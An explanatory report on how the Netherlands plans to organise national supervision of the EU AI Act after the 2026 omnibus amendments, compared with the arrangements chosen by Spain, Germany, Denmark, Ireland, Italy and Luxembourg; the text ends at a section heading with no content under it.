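# Dutch supervision of the EU AI Act compared with other member states

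## What the AI Act requires of national supervisors

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It imposes duties on providers (those who develop AI systems and put them on the market) and deployers (organisations that use them), and these duties become stricter as the risk to people rises. The rules are the same in all 27 member states, but each state chooses its own supervisors. The Netherlands plans to use ten existing authorities, Spain created a new agency, and Germany chose its federal regulator for telecoms, energy, post and rail networks.

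How much choice a member state has in organising supervision depends mostly on Articles 70, 74 and 77 of the Act. The EU partly changed this in July 2026 by adopting a package of amendments usually called the AI omnibus.

### Which rules, and who enforces them

The Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring, where an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them worse for it. Social scoring has been illegal since February 2025, as Monterie explains in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (2026), an article for the Dutch IT magazine Computable.

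High-risk AI systems are legal, but they carry the strictest requirements short of a ban. A system can be high-risk under Annex I or Annex III. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI that works as a safety component in a product under those laws is high-risk if the product needs an independent check before sale. AI in a medical device is a typical case. Annex III lists uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also mentions education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

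Transparency duties are lighter but apply much more widely. For example, people who chat with a customer-service bot must be told that they are dealing with AI.

A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, the large models such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 on which other companies build their products. Only the European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, while national authorities enforce the rules on AI systems. Marcelin (2026) calls this division a hybrid in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from model developers, evaluate their models, fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order a model off the market, though the Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with developers.

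The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed how supervision is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in its group. It also supervises any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that a model developer runs on its own model, while a Dutch authority supervises a recruitment tool that a Dutch start-up builds on the same model. A municipality that uses the chatbot also stays under national supervision, because the AI Office's exclusive competence covers deployers only when they belong to the provider's group.

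The legislators exempted several fields from the rule on own-model systems. National authorities still supervise AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has four months to announce whether it will act and, if not, why. The authority has no right to take over the case, even if the AI Office decides not to act. When the omnibus was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies raised the concern that national authorities could not step in where the AI Office did nothing, according to a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

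### Article 70: the minimum every state must have

Every member state needs at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A notifying authority assesses and recognises notified bodies, the organisations that may certify high-risk AI systems before they are sold. It does not test the systems itself. A market surveillance authority checks systems once they are on the market and can order corrections and withdrawals or impose fines.

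Providers of high-risk systems must give the market surveillance authority full access to documentation and to the data sets used in training and testing. The authority can obtain source code only if it shows that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and that documents and tests have not been enough. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority, and the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes such complaints as essential to enforcement.

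Member states have wide freedom to choose the type of body that supervises the Act. They may appoint one authority or divide the work among many, and a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu allows "any kind of public entity". Each state must designate one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states.

The European Commission's *Article 70* requires these authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias", but it has no rules on who can appoint or dismiss their heads. Ireland's contact point on the Commission's list is a government minister. States must provide enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technology, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. They must review these needs every year and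 report to the Commission every two years on whether money and staff are adequate. There is no minimum budget or headcount, so each government first judges for itself what is adequate.

### Article 74: the defaults and the gaps

For high-risk AI in Annex I products, the default supervisor is the authority that already oversees the product. For example, the inspectors who check medical devices also check the AI inside them. Where the product law already has equivalent procedures for dealing with unsafe products, they use those. For high-risk AI that a bank or insurer uses in direct connection with its financial services, the default is the financial supervisor. In both cases, the European Commission's *Article 74* allows a state to designate another authority "in appropriate circumstances", provided that it ensures coordination. The article doesn't define these circumstances, so a government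 with a reason to depart from the default has room to do so.

The product rule brings in a very large number of bodies. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reaches its total by counting the regulators for 38 categories of products along with data protection, financial and other supervisors. Even a state that advertises a single AI regulator will normally have product inspectorates working beside it. The omnibus took machinery, a big category, out of this arrangement. Machinery now follows its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

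A stricter rule covers high-risk AI in law enforcement, in migration and border control, and in justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for those purposes. Under Article 74(8), the state must designate either its data protection authority or another body under the same conditions that EU law sets for data protection supervision of the police. Those conditions guarantee much more independence than Article 70 does, because the supervisor may take no instructions from anyone. The rule is stricter because the deployer in these fields is usually the state itself.

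Market surveillance also may not affect the independence of judicial authorities or interfere with them when they act in their judicial capacity. AI for the administration of justice is on the high-risk list, so a state has the difficult task of arranging supervision of these systems that doesn't extend to how judges decide cases.

Article 74 sets no default supervisor for the rest of Annex III, which includes hiring and education, or for the bans and the transparency duties. National models can differ substantially in these areas.

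| Field | Supervisor under the Act | Room for the state |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office | None |
| Systems built on the developer's own model, or part of very large platforms | AI Office | None, except in the fields carved out for national authorities |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | Existing product authority | Another body in appropriate circumstances, with coordination |
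| High-risk AI in financial services | Financial supervisor | Another body in appropriate circumstances, with coordination |
| High-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes | Data protection authority or an equally independent body | A choice between these two |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring | No default | Wide |
| Bans and transparency duties | No default | Wide |

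### The data protection authorities' claim

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, proposed in a July 2024 statement that its members fill that gap. It asked member states to designate data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes. It also asked them to consider doing so for other high-risk systems, especially in sectors where the processing of personal data is likely to affect people's rights. The EDPB wanted any data protection authority given this role to be the single point of contact as well.

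The EDPB's reasons were that data protection authorities already have experience with the effects of AI on fundamental rights, that they are fully independent, and that most AI systems process personal data. It also thought that joining the two roles would improve coordination and give companies more legal certainty. It asked for clear procedures for cooperation in the fields where other regulators would stay in charge. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*, a law firm's summary, mentions product safety, competition, media, finance and consumer protection.

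The statement does not bind any government, and in it regulators are asking for a bigger remit. The EDPB also slightly overstated the law by presenting the designation for policing and justice as something the Act already indicated, although Article 74(8) allows an equally independent alternative. The independence argument is strong where public bodies use AI on citizens. The expertise argument is weaker for AI that controls a power grid, for example, and data protection is only one of the fields of knowledge Article 70 lists.

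Commenting on the omnibus proposal in January 2026, the EDPB's chair made the narrower claim that data protection authorities must keep a central role where personal data are concerned. In their joint opinion on the proposal, the EDPB and the EDPS (2026), which supervises the EU's own institutions, also opposed letting providers skip public registration when they judge that their Annex III system is not high-risk. The adopted omnibus keeps the registration but requires less information in it. National authorities can therefore still see who has claimed the exemption and ask for the assessment behind it.

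### Article 77: access for fundamental rights authorities

Article 77 gives equality bodies and other institutions that protect fundamental rights access to records held by enforcers and companies, but it does not make them enforcers of the AI Act. Each member state had to publish a list of these fundamental rights authorities by 2 November 2024, and CMS counts 208 such authorities across the EU.

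Under the original Article 77 of the AI Act, a national body that enforces fundamental rights law could request documentation on Annex III systems and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the omnibus, the body sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must hand over the documentation and, where necessary, get it from the provider or deployer first. Requests are no longer limited to Annex III systems. If the documentation does not settle whether someone broke fundamental rights law, the body can still ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system.

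The change gives companies a single point of contact. An equality body gains wider access but depends on how quickly the market surveillance authority acts, because the duty to respond "without undue delay" has no fixed deadline. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to question a company directly. The change also makes a state's choice under Article 70 more important, since a poorly staffed market surveillance authority can now delay other watchdogs' work as well as its own.

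### Fines

Article 99 sets maximum fines in three tiers. The maximum for a banned practice, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, except for banned practices.

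Member states must write their own penalty rules within these ceilings, and they may add warnings and other non-monetary measures. The Dutch implementation bill of April 2026 is meant to set these rules for the Netherlands. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises up to the same ceilings, and it can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply.

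### The timetable after the omnibus

States had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 Marcelin found only eight of 27 contact points on the Commission's list. The omnibus left that deadline unchanged but postponed much of what the authorities are supposed to enforce. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and the Official Journal of the European Union published the final version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later, less than a week before the high-risk rules for Annex III would have started to apply.

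| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Designation of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | New | 2 December 2026 |
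| At least one national regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which companies can develop and test an AI system under a supervisor's oversight before they sell it. Member states may set one up jointly, and data protection authorities must take part when the system processes personal data.

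The European Parliament and Council justified the delay for high-risk systems on the grounds that technical standards were late and governments had been slow to establish national authorities. The EDPB and EDPS had asked them to keep delays to a minimum. The postponement increases the number of exempt systems, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Further units of the same model share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

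Until December 2027, national supervisors will mostly enforce the bans and the transparency duties. Article 74 assigns default supervisors only for high-risk systems, so a state that has not designated its own supervisor has none for the rules now in force.

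## The Dutch plan, from the regulators' advice of 2024 to the bill of April 2026

In April 2026 the Netherlands still had no designated supervisors, although Dutch regulators had been working on a plan since 2023. The government had asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), to lead the work. The AP also coordinates how Dutch regulators supervise algorithms. More than 20 regulators worked together in a group chaired by the RDI because, according to the RDI, none of them could supervise AI systems alone. In 2024 the Ministry of Economic Affairs gave the RDI and the AP's algorithm department €3.1 million for the preparations, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament.

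### The regulators' advice

The AP and the RDI sent the government interim advice in November 2023 and May 2024. Their final advice, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), followed on 7 November 2024. Both had an interest in the outcome, since the advice proposed giving the AP the most work and making the two of them coordinators. But they drafted it in workshops with the other regulators, and two joint bodies of Dutch regulators approved each round.

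Supervision of AI in regulated products was easier to assign because five inspectorates already checked toys, lifts, medical devices and the other products concerned. The AP and the RDI recommended that each inspectorate remain responsible for its own products.

Annex III was harder, because most of its fields had no market surveillance authority. In 2023 the regulators saw two options. The government could give each field to the nearest sector regulator, so that the education inspectorate, for example, would supervise AI in schools. Or it could give many fields to one broad authority, which would draw on the sector regulators' knowledge.

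By May 2024 the regulators had reviewed each field in Annex III and preferred the broad authority for most of them. An education inspector supervises schools, whereas market surveillance mainly concerns the companies that build and sell the software, which may have no other connection with education. Each sector inspectorate would also have needed the powers of a market surveillance authority and its own specialists in AI and fundamental rights.

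The AP and the RDI acknowledged that the AP was also new to market surveillance, so the inspectorates' inexperience alone was no reason to prefer the AP. The better argument was that only one organisation would have to learn the job instead of several. The AP also already supervised many developers and users of AI under data protection law, and it met the Act's stricter rule on independence for policing, migration and democratic processes.

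Two Annex III fields already had suitable supervisors. For critical infrastructure, the regulators proposed the RDI for digital networks, gas, heating and electricity, and the transport and environment inspectorate (ILT) for road traffic and water. For credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, they proposed the financial conduct regulator (AFM) and the central bank (DNB). The Act treats financial firms as meeting some of its requirements if they comply with financial law, so the regulators wanted the same supervisors to enforce both the Act and financial law. The AP would supervise credit scoring outside the financial sector.

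The sector inspectorates were to keep their existing work and help set priorities for AI supervision. The AP and the RDI gave the example of a system that nearly all secondary schools use to assess their pupils. If it turned out to discriminate, the market surveillance authority could order a recall and restrict its use in the meantime, and schools across the country would suddenly lose their means of assessment. The authority would therefore need to plan these measures with the education inspectorate.

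The regulators also proposed that the AP supervise the bans and the transparency duties, with exceptions for financial firms. Many of the bans are closely related to Annex III fields such as biometrics. The transparency duties cover systems such as chatbots and image generators, which often fall outside every high-risk field or within several at once. Dividing these duties by field would have split up the work and still required another authority for systems outside every field.

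### What the government kept and changed

On 20 April 2026 the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs and climate, wrote to parliament that the government planned to designate ten market surveillance authorities and had adopted most of the regulators' advice. At the same time, the government published the implementation bill, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, for consultation.

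Eight of the ten are regulators: the AP, the RDI, the ILT, the AFM, DNB, the food and product safety authority (NVWA), the labour inspectorate (NLA) and the health inspectorate (IGJ). The other two, the procurator-general at the Supreme Court and the president of the Council of State's judicial division, are judicial officers who would supervise only the courts' AI.

| Field | Advice of November 2024 | Letter of April 2026 |
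|---|---|---|
| Toys, gas appliances | NVWA | NVWA |
| Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres | NLA | NLA |
| Machinery, protective equipment | NVWA (consumer), NLA (professional) | Same |
| Recreational boats, cableways | ILT | ILT |
| Radio equipment | RDI | RDI |
| Medical devices | IGJ | IGJ |
| AI that crosses product fields | RDI | No separate authority |
| Biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, emergency calls | AP | AP |
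| Policing, migration, democratic processes | AP | AP |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT | RDI or ILT |
| Credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing | AFM and DNB, with the AP outside finance | Same |
| Administration of justice | AP | Procurator-general and president of the judicial division |
| Banned practices | AP, with the AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial firms | Same |
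| Transparency duties | AP, with the AFM and DNB for most duties of financial firms | AP, with the AFM and DNB for financial firms |

The state secretary gave two main reasons for this division. Organisations should deal with regulators they already know, and where no regulator was an obvious fit, a single authority would prevent further fragmentation. The first reason only partly applies to companies that use AI for several purposes. For example, a bank would deal with the AFM and DNB about credit scoring but with the AP about its recruitment software.

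The state secretary did not list the departures from the advice. PRO, a party in parliament, later asked for them in the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a set of written questions from the committee on digital affairs. The biggest departure in the table concerns the courts. Another is that the RDI lost its proposed power to take on cases that cross product fields. In an example from the advice, faulty AI in a factory machine makes food unsafe. The labour inspectorate supervises the machine and the NVWA supervises the food, and it is unclear which of them is responsible. Under the government's plan, the inspectorates would have to settle such cases between themselves.

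The government also made the RDI the single point of contact, a role on which the regulators had made no recommendation. This went against the EDPB's request that data protection authorities combine that role with market surveillance. The state secretary gave no reason for choosing the RDI over the AP.

The regulators had wanted the RDI to assess certifiers of high-risk systems if the certifiers' work crosses product fields or falls outside Annex I. The government kept the ministers who already act as notifying authorities for products and added the Minister of Economic Affairs for biometrics, with RDI staff doing the work. Providers in the other Annex III fields may assess their own systems, so those fields need no notifying authority.

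### What the implementation bill adds

The bill mostly puts this plan into legal form. According to the law publication Conventus Law, the government aimed for "pure and low-burden" implementation and did not use the Act's limited options for extra national requirements. For AI in products, the bill amends the laws on consumer goods, medical devices, radio equipment, cableways and boats. For most other AI, it creates new powers.

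Inspectors could use a false identity to obtain an AI system if they wrote a report explaining why this was necessary. They could enter a home without the resident's consent if an investigating judge gave permission. If a system posed a serious risk and no other measure would work, an authority could order someone to remove online content or restrict access to a website or app. That order would also need a judge's permission and could not lead to internet traffic being blocked or filtered. The authorities could impose fines up to the Act's ceilings and charge companies for the costs of supervision. Companies could submit the required documentation in Dutch or English.

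The bill differs from the letter in a few places. It names the ministers of economic affairs and of infrastructure instead of the RDI and the ILT, because these inspectorates are part of their ministries. The ministers would divide supervision of critical infrastructure between them in a later regulation. The legal contact point would therefore be a minister, as in Ireland, even though the RDI would do the work.

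The letter and the bill also differ on financial firms. The letter assigns the AFM only the bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, while the bill lists the AP, the AFM and DNB for all banned practices. For transparency, the bill names the AP and the AFM but not DNB. A later ministerial regulation is to limit each authority to certain categories of companies and other operators. That could separate banks from other firms, but the bill does not provide for dividing the bans themselves, so the government may have to change the bill's wording if it wants to divide them as the letter does.

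The bill also assigns Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, to the AP, the AFM and DNB. The letter does not mention this duty.

### Supervising the courts

The regulators had proposed that the AP supervise AI in the administration of justice, but the AP and the RDI wrote that someone still had to work out what the Act's protection of judicial independence meant in practice.

The government responded by proposing to keep supervision within the judiciary. The procurator-general would supervise AI at the district courts, the courts of appeal, the Supreme Court, two specialised appeal tribunals and the procurator-general's own office. The president of the Council of State's judicial division would supervise AI there. The bill excludes both officers from the new inspection and enforcement powers, so neither could impose a fine.

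The bill creates a complaints procedure for the courts under the procurator-general. Anyone who believes a court broke the Act in its judicial work could ask the procurator-general to seek a Supreme Court investigation, unless the complaint concerned the content of a judgment. The procurator-general could refuse, for example if the complaint was clearly unfounded, and could also start a case without a complaint. The Supreme Court would then decide in writing whether the court had broken the Act.

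This keeps regulators and ministers away from judges, but the supervision is weaker and less independent of the people it covers. The Supreme Court would rule on complaints about its own AI, and the procurator-general would handle complaints about the procurator-general's office. The bill has no similar complaints procedure for the Council of State's judicial division.

### Coordination and the joint sandbox

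Ten authorities applying one law could easily interpret the same term differently. The RDI and the AP would therefore coordinate supervision and help the other authorities build expertise. The bill requires the two to publish a protocol on how they will cooperate, although here too it names the minister instead of the RDI. All the national authorities designated under the Act must also agree on a joint protocol that includes arrangements for interpreting the Act's terms as uniformly as possible.

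Neither coordinator could overrule another authority, and the bill has no rule for deciding which authority leads when their powers overlap. The AP and the RDI had suggested that the regulators settle disagreements in a cooperation agreement. The authorities could still do this in their protocol, but the bill does not require it.

The AP and the RDI had also called for a firm legal basis for cooperation with sector regulators that would not become market surveillance authorities, such as the education inspectorate and the consumer and competition authority (ACM). The bill goes less far. It lets ministers name authorities with which a market surveillance authority can share information, but the mandatory protocol does not cover sector regulators. In the school example, the bill would not require the AP to agree in advance with the education inspectorate on how to handle a recall.

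Fundamental rights authorities must make agreements with each other and with the market surveillance authorities where their work requires it. The regulators had recommended at least the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the AP for this role. The government's list also includes the two judicial officers and the boards of the two specialised appeal tribunals. The AP would be both a fundamental rights authority and a market surveillance authority, so if its data protection staff wanted documents about a hiring system under Article 77, they would have to request them from colleagues within the AP.

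The authorities would run one regulatory sandbox for all sectors. According to the state secretary, it would offer companies legal and technical advice but no computing infrastructure or data, and it could not suspend any rules. Each authority would handle the systems it would later supervise on the market. If several authorities were responsible for a system, the bill would let any of them admit it after informing the others, whereas the regulators had proposed one lead authority for each project. An authority could limit its places and refuse applications once they were full. If a company wanted to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, the AP would first advise on whether the Act's conditions were met.

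### The separation inside the AP

The AP would apply both data protection law, which governs how organisations handle personal data, and the AI Act, which builds on product safety law and covers systems that may use no personal data. The AP wanted to keep the new task recognisably separate, as it had done with its coordination of algorithm supervision.

The government went further and wrote the separation into its bill. AI supervision would rank equally with data protection supervision. The AP would have to make one board member other than the chair responsible for AI supervision. A decision on AI would be valid only if that member voted for it, though the member could not take one alone. The AP would also have to separate the staff for the two tasks, except in operations and support. Its advisory council would also advise on trustworthy AI, including support for innovation.

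The separation could stop data protection specialists from treating every AI case as a privacy case. It could also reduce one of the benefits of choosing the AP, since the regulators had partly relied on its data protection experience. Much would depend on how freely the two groups of staff could work together, which the bill leaves largely to the AP.

The bill would also let the minister of economic affairs, after consulting the minister of justice, set policy rules on how the AP handles the sandbox, real-world tests, cooperation and coordination. These rules could not cover the AP's enforcement powers or its work on high-risk AI in policing, migration and democratic processes, where the Act requires the strongest independence. The finance minister could set similar rules for the AFM and DNB.

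### Why the government accepted a late law

The state secretary wrote that the government had chosen to design the system carefully and accepted that the law would probably come into force later than the Act required. But in May 2024 the regulators had said that designating a supervisor for the bans was particularly urgent, and in November they had asked the government to give it priority. The letter to parliament came 17 months after their final advice.

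The state secretary also expected the AI omnibus to postpone some of the rules. That argument does not apply to the existing bans, which the omnibus left in force and the regulators considered most urgent.

The Act's duties apply to companies directly, even without a Dutch law. But the authorities get their formal task and powers under the Act only when the Dutch law enters into force. Until then, they can use only the powers they have under other laws. The AP can act against the unlawful use of personal data, and the ACM can act against companies that use algorithms to mislead consumers. These powers cover many banned practices, but not all. As the state secretary noted, manipulative AI often but not always uses personal data, and the ACM's powers may not help outside consumer markets.

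Bills that implement EU law do not require a public consultation, but the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering considered one desirable because of public interest in AI. It was to last six weeks. Meanwhile, each proposed authority would assess whether it could carry out its new tasks, and the AP, the Council for the Judiciary and the advisory board on regulatory burden would review the bill. The ministry planned to bring a revised version to the cabinet around the summer and then send it to the Council of State for advice. Parliament would receive the bill only after the Council had given its advice and the government had found all the money for the bill.

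## What Spain, Germany and other member states chose

Most member states that have published a plan follow one of three models. In a single-authority model, one body supervises most AI systems outside regulated products and finance. In a distributed model, several existing regulators each supervise AI in their own field. In a data-protection-led model, the data protection authority supervises AI wherever the law names no other regulator. The Dutch plan combines the last two, since ten authorities share the work but the data protection authority (AP) supervises most of the uses listed in Annex III.

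### Spain: an agency still waiting for its law

Spain chose a single authority while the AI Act was still a Commission proposal. Its budget law for 2022 authorised the government to propose a law creating an agency for AI supervision. The government approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023, almost ten months before the EU adopted the Act. BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), published in Spain's official gazette, provides for a state agency with its own legal personality and assets, autonomy in its management and administrative powers. The agency, AESIA, belongs to the digital ministry, so it is closer to the government than a data protection authority is.

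The statute could not settle how AESIA and other Spanish regulators would divide the fields covered by the Act, because the Act was not yet final. That required a further law, and the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) presented a first draft in March 2025, announcing that the draft would follow the urgent procedure.

The draft made AESIA the default supervisor, which would have put it in charge of hiring, education and most other Annex III uses. The data protection agency (AEPD) would supervise biometric systems and AI used by the police and border authorities. The General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spanish judges, would supervise AI in the courts, and the Central Electoral Board would supervise AI that affects elections. In finance, the draft named the Bank of Spain for credit scoring, the insurance directorate for insurance and the securities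 regulator for capital markets. Existing product authorities would keep responsibility for their products. The draft divided enforcement of the bans in a similar way, with AESIA responsible for those that no other body covered.

Despite the urgent procedure, the cabinet took another 14 months to send a bill to Congress. When it did so on 26 May 2026, the text had become an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in Congress. It also went further than the Act in one respect. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026), it would create an inventory of the AI systems that the central government's public bodies use in administrative procedures. The Dutch government, by contrast, chose not to add national requirements.

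The bill kept the plan for AESIA to work alongside sector regulators, according to a June 2026 overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how member states implement the Act. The bill also proposed the government's Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence as notifying authority. Members of Congress had until 30 June to propose amendments (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026).

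Congress never voted on the bill. The government brought the general election forward to 29 November (Europa Press, *Medidas económicas aprobadas por el Gobierno antes de las elecciones del 29N*, 2026), and bills still before Congress lapsed. *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (Caballero, 2026), an article for the public broadcaster RTVE, lists the AI law among them. If the next government wants such a law, it will have to introduce a new bill, which may divide the fields differently.

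Spain therefore had the EU's first dedicated AI supervisor but, as of December 2026, no law dividing the Act's fields between that supervisor and the others. The Netherlands does not need to build a new organisation, and a Dutch bill sets out the division of fields in detail. Neither country has yet given its chosen authorities full powers.

### Denmark, Ireland, Italy and Luxembourg

Denmark's law entered into force on 2 August 2025, the day of the EU deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute, the law made the Agency for Digital Government the contact point, the notifying authority and the coordinator of market surveillance. The agency shares market surveillance with the data protection authority and the Court Administration. For the courts, the Danish law, like the Dutch bill, keeps supervision close to the judiciary, but it uses the body that runs the courts, while the Dutch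 bill relies on two senior judicial officers.

Ireland went furthest towards a distributed model, designating 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. It did so in 2025 by statutory instrument, which a minister can sign without a new act of parliament. That helps explain why Ireland was faster than the Netherlands even though it had more authorities to organise. The enterprise minister became the temporary single point of contact. A new National AI Office was to take over that role and coordinate the other authorities by 2 August 2026. The Dutch plan has no such office and leaves coordination to the AP and the RDI, which also supervise their own fields.

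Italy gave the main roles to two government agencies under a law in force since 10 October 2025. The National Cybersecurity Agency is the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy is the notifying authority. By the Future of Life Institute's dates, the Danish law was in force two months before Italy's, although the institute calls Italy the first member state to pass a national law implementing the Act.

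Luxembourg's plan is the clearest example of supervision led by a data protection authority. A December 2024 bill would make the National Commission for Data Protection both the main market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. The EDPB had asked for this combination, and no other member state in the institute's overview proposes it. The Dutch plan gives the AP a similar share of the supervision but makes the RDI the contact point. Luxembourg's plan was still a bill in June 2026.

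### Germany: a default regulator with many exceptions

Germany decided later than Denmark, Ireland and Italy. The federal cabinet adopted a draft on 10 February 2026, the Bundestag passed the law on 11 June, and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, consented on 10 July, according to the institute and a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The law took effect on 29 July, four days before the Act's transparency duties did.

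The final text, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority for everything the law does not assign to another authority. This provides a supervisor for uses that have no default one under the AI Act. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) lists AI in worker management, education and critical infrastructure among its fields, along with AI in radio equipment, which it already supervised.

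The Bundesnetzagentur also enforces the bans and the transparency duties, but only in its own fields, because Germany gives this task to whichever authority supervises the field. The Dutch plan would give it to the AP in almost every field, with exceptions for financial firms. A German company therefore deals with fewer authorities for a single product, while the Dutch arrangement makes it easier to interpret a ban the same way across sectors.

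#### Products and finance

In Germany, the authorities that already supervise Annex I products also supervise the AI in them. In March 2026 the Bundesrat asked for a simpler arrangement in which the Bundesnetzagentur would cover these products as well (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026), but the final law kept the product authorities. The Bundesnetzagentur's explanation is that companies should keep the contacts they know. The Dutch state secretary gave the same reason, among others, for the Dutch division of supervision.

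The financial supervisor, BaFin, is responsible for AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity. The law lists 25 categories of supervised firms, from banks and insurers to crypto service providers and crowdfunding platforms. BaFin's remit is wider than the Act's default for finance because it covers all AI systems with this connection, not just high-risk ones. But a bank's recruitment software has no such connection, so the Bundesnetzagentur supervises it, much as the AP would in the Netherlands.

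#### The independent chamber

Germany's law creates an independent AI market surveillance chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for these purposes. Article 74(8) allows this as an alternative to supervision by the data protection authority.

The chamber's three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. They decide by simple majority, and nobody may give them instructions. Staff who work for the chamber answer only to its members during that work. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, starting with a report on 2026.

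The same three people run the regulator and sit in the chamber, so the two are separated mainly by rules on instructions and staff. The Dutch AP is already independent, and the bill instead separates AI supervision from data protection within it.

The chamber can examine whether a face recognition system meets the Act's requirements, but it cannot review whether the police followed the rules on authorising and using it in a particular case.

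#### What the Länder supervise

The largest exception concerns public bodies of the Länder. An authority chosen under each Land's law supervises the AI systems that these bodies use, supply or put into service. Simmons & Simmons give schools, the police and the courts as examples of such bodies. Germany's 16 Länder run most of its policing and schools, so the chamber's work on policing mainly concerns federal bodies such as the Federal Police.

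The Länder may delegate their supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur. If none did, a company selling one assessment tool to public schools across Germany could have 16 supervisors. In the Netherlands, the AP would be the only supervisor for the same tool.

Land authorities also supervise AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. Another exception protects the federal tax administration. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority has broken the Act in its tax work, it may use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. The Bundesnetzagentur can set a deadline for the ministry's answer. If the two have not agreed by then, the ministry takes over the case and supervises an authority in its own field of government.

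German authorities also cannot fine public bodies under the Act. Before taking measures against a public body, a market surveillance authority must normally give the office that oversees it a chance to comment. The authority may skip this step in urgent cases, unless the public body is a law enforcement authority.

#### Coordination and complaints

A coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur is meant to help the authorities in this system work together. It gives the other authorities expert help with complex decisions on request, and it works towards common answers to legal questions that affect several fields. It can set up a committee of federal and Land authorities for this purpose. Like the two Dutch coordinators, it cannot overrule another authority.

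The Bundesnetzagentur is also the single point of contact and the central complaints office. Someone who does not know which authority is responsible can complain there. The office forwards the complaint and, if another market surveillance authority is responsible, tells the person which one. An authority that receives a complaint in its own field must send the Bundesnetzagentur a copy, which should give it an overview of complaints nationwide.

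German data protection authorities keep their powers under data protection law, and market surveillance authorities must involve them in cases that concern data protection. But the federal law does not make any data protection authority a market surveillance authority, which is the biggest difference from the Dutch plan. A Land could still choose its own data protection authority as the market surveillance authority for its public bodies.

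The government must evaluate the structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and again within three years. The high-risk rules for Annex III start in December 2027, so the first evaluation will cover less than two months under them. It will mostly show how the authorities have worked together on the bans and the transparency duties.

### Four AI systems in three countries

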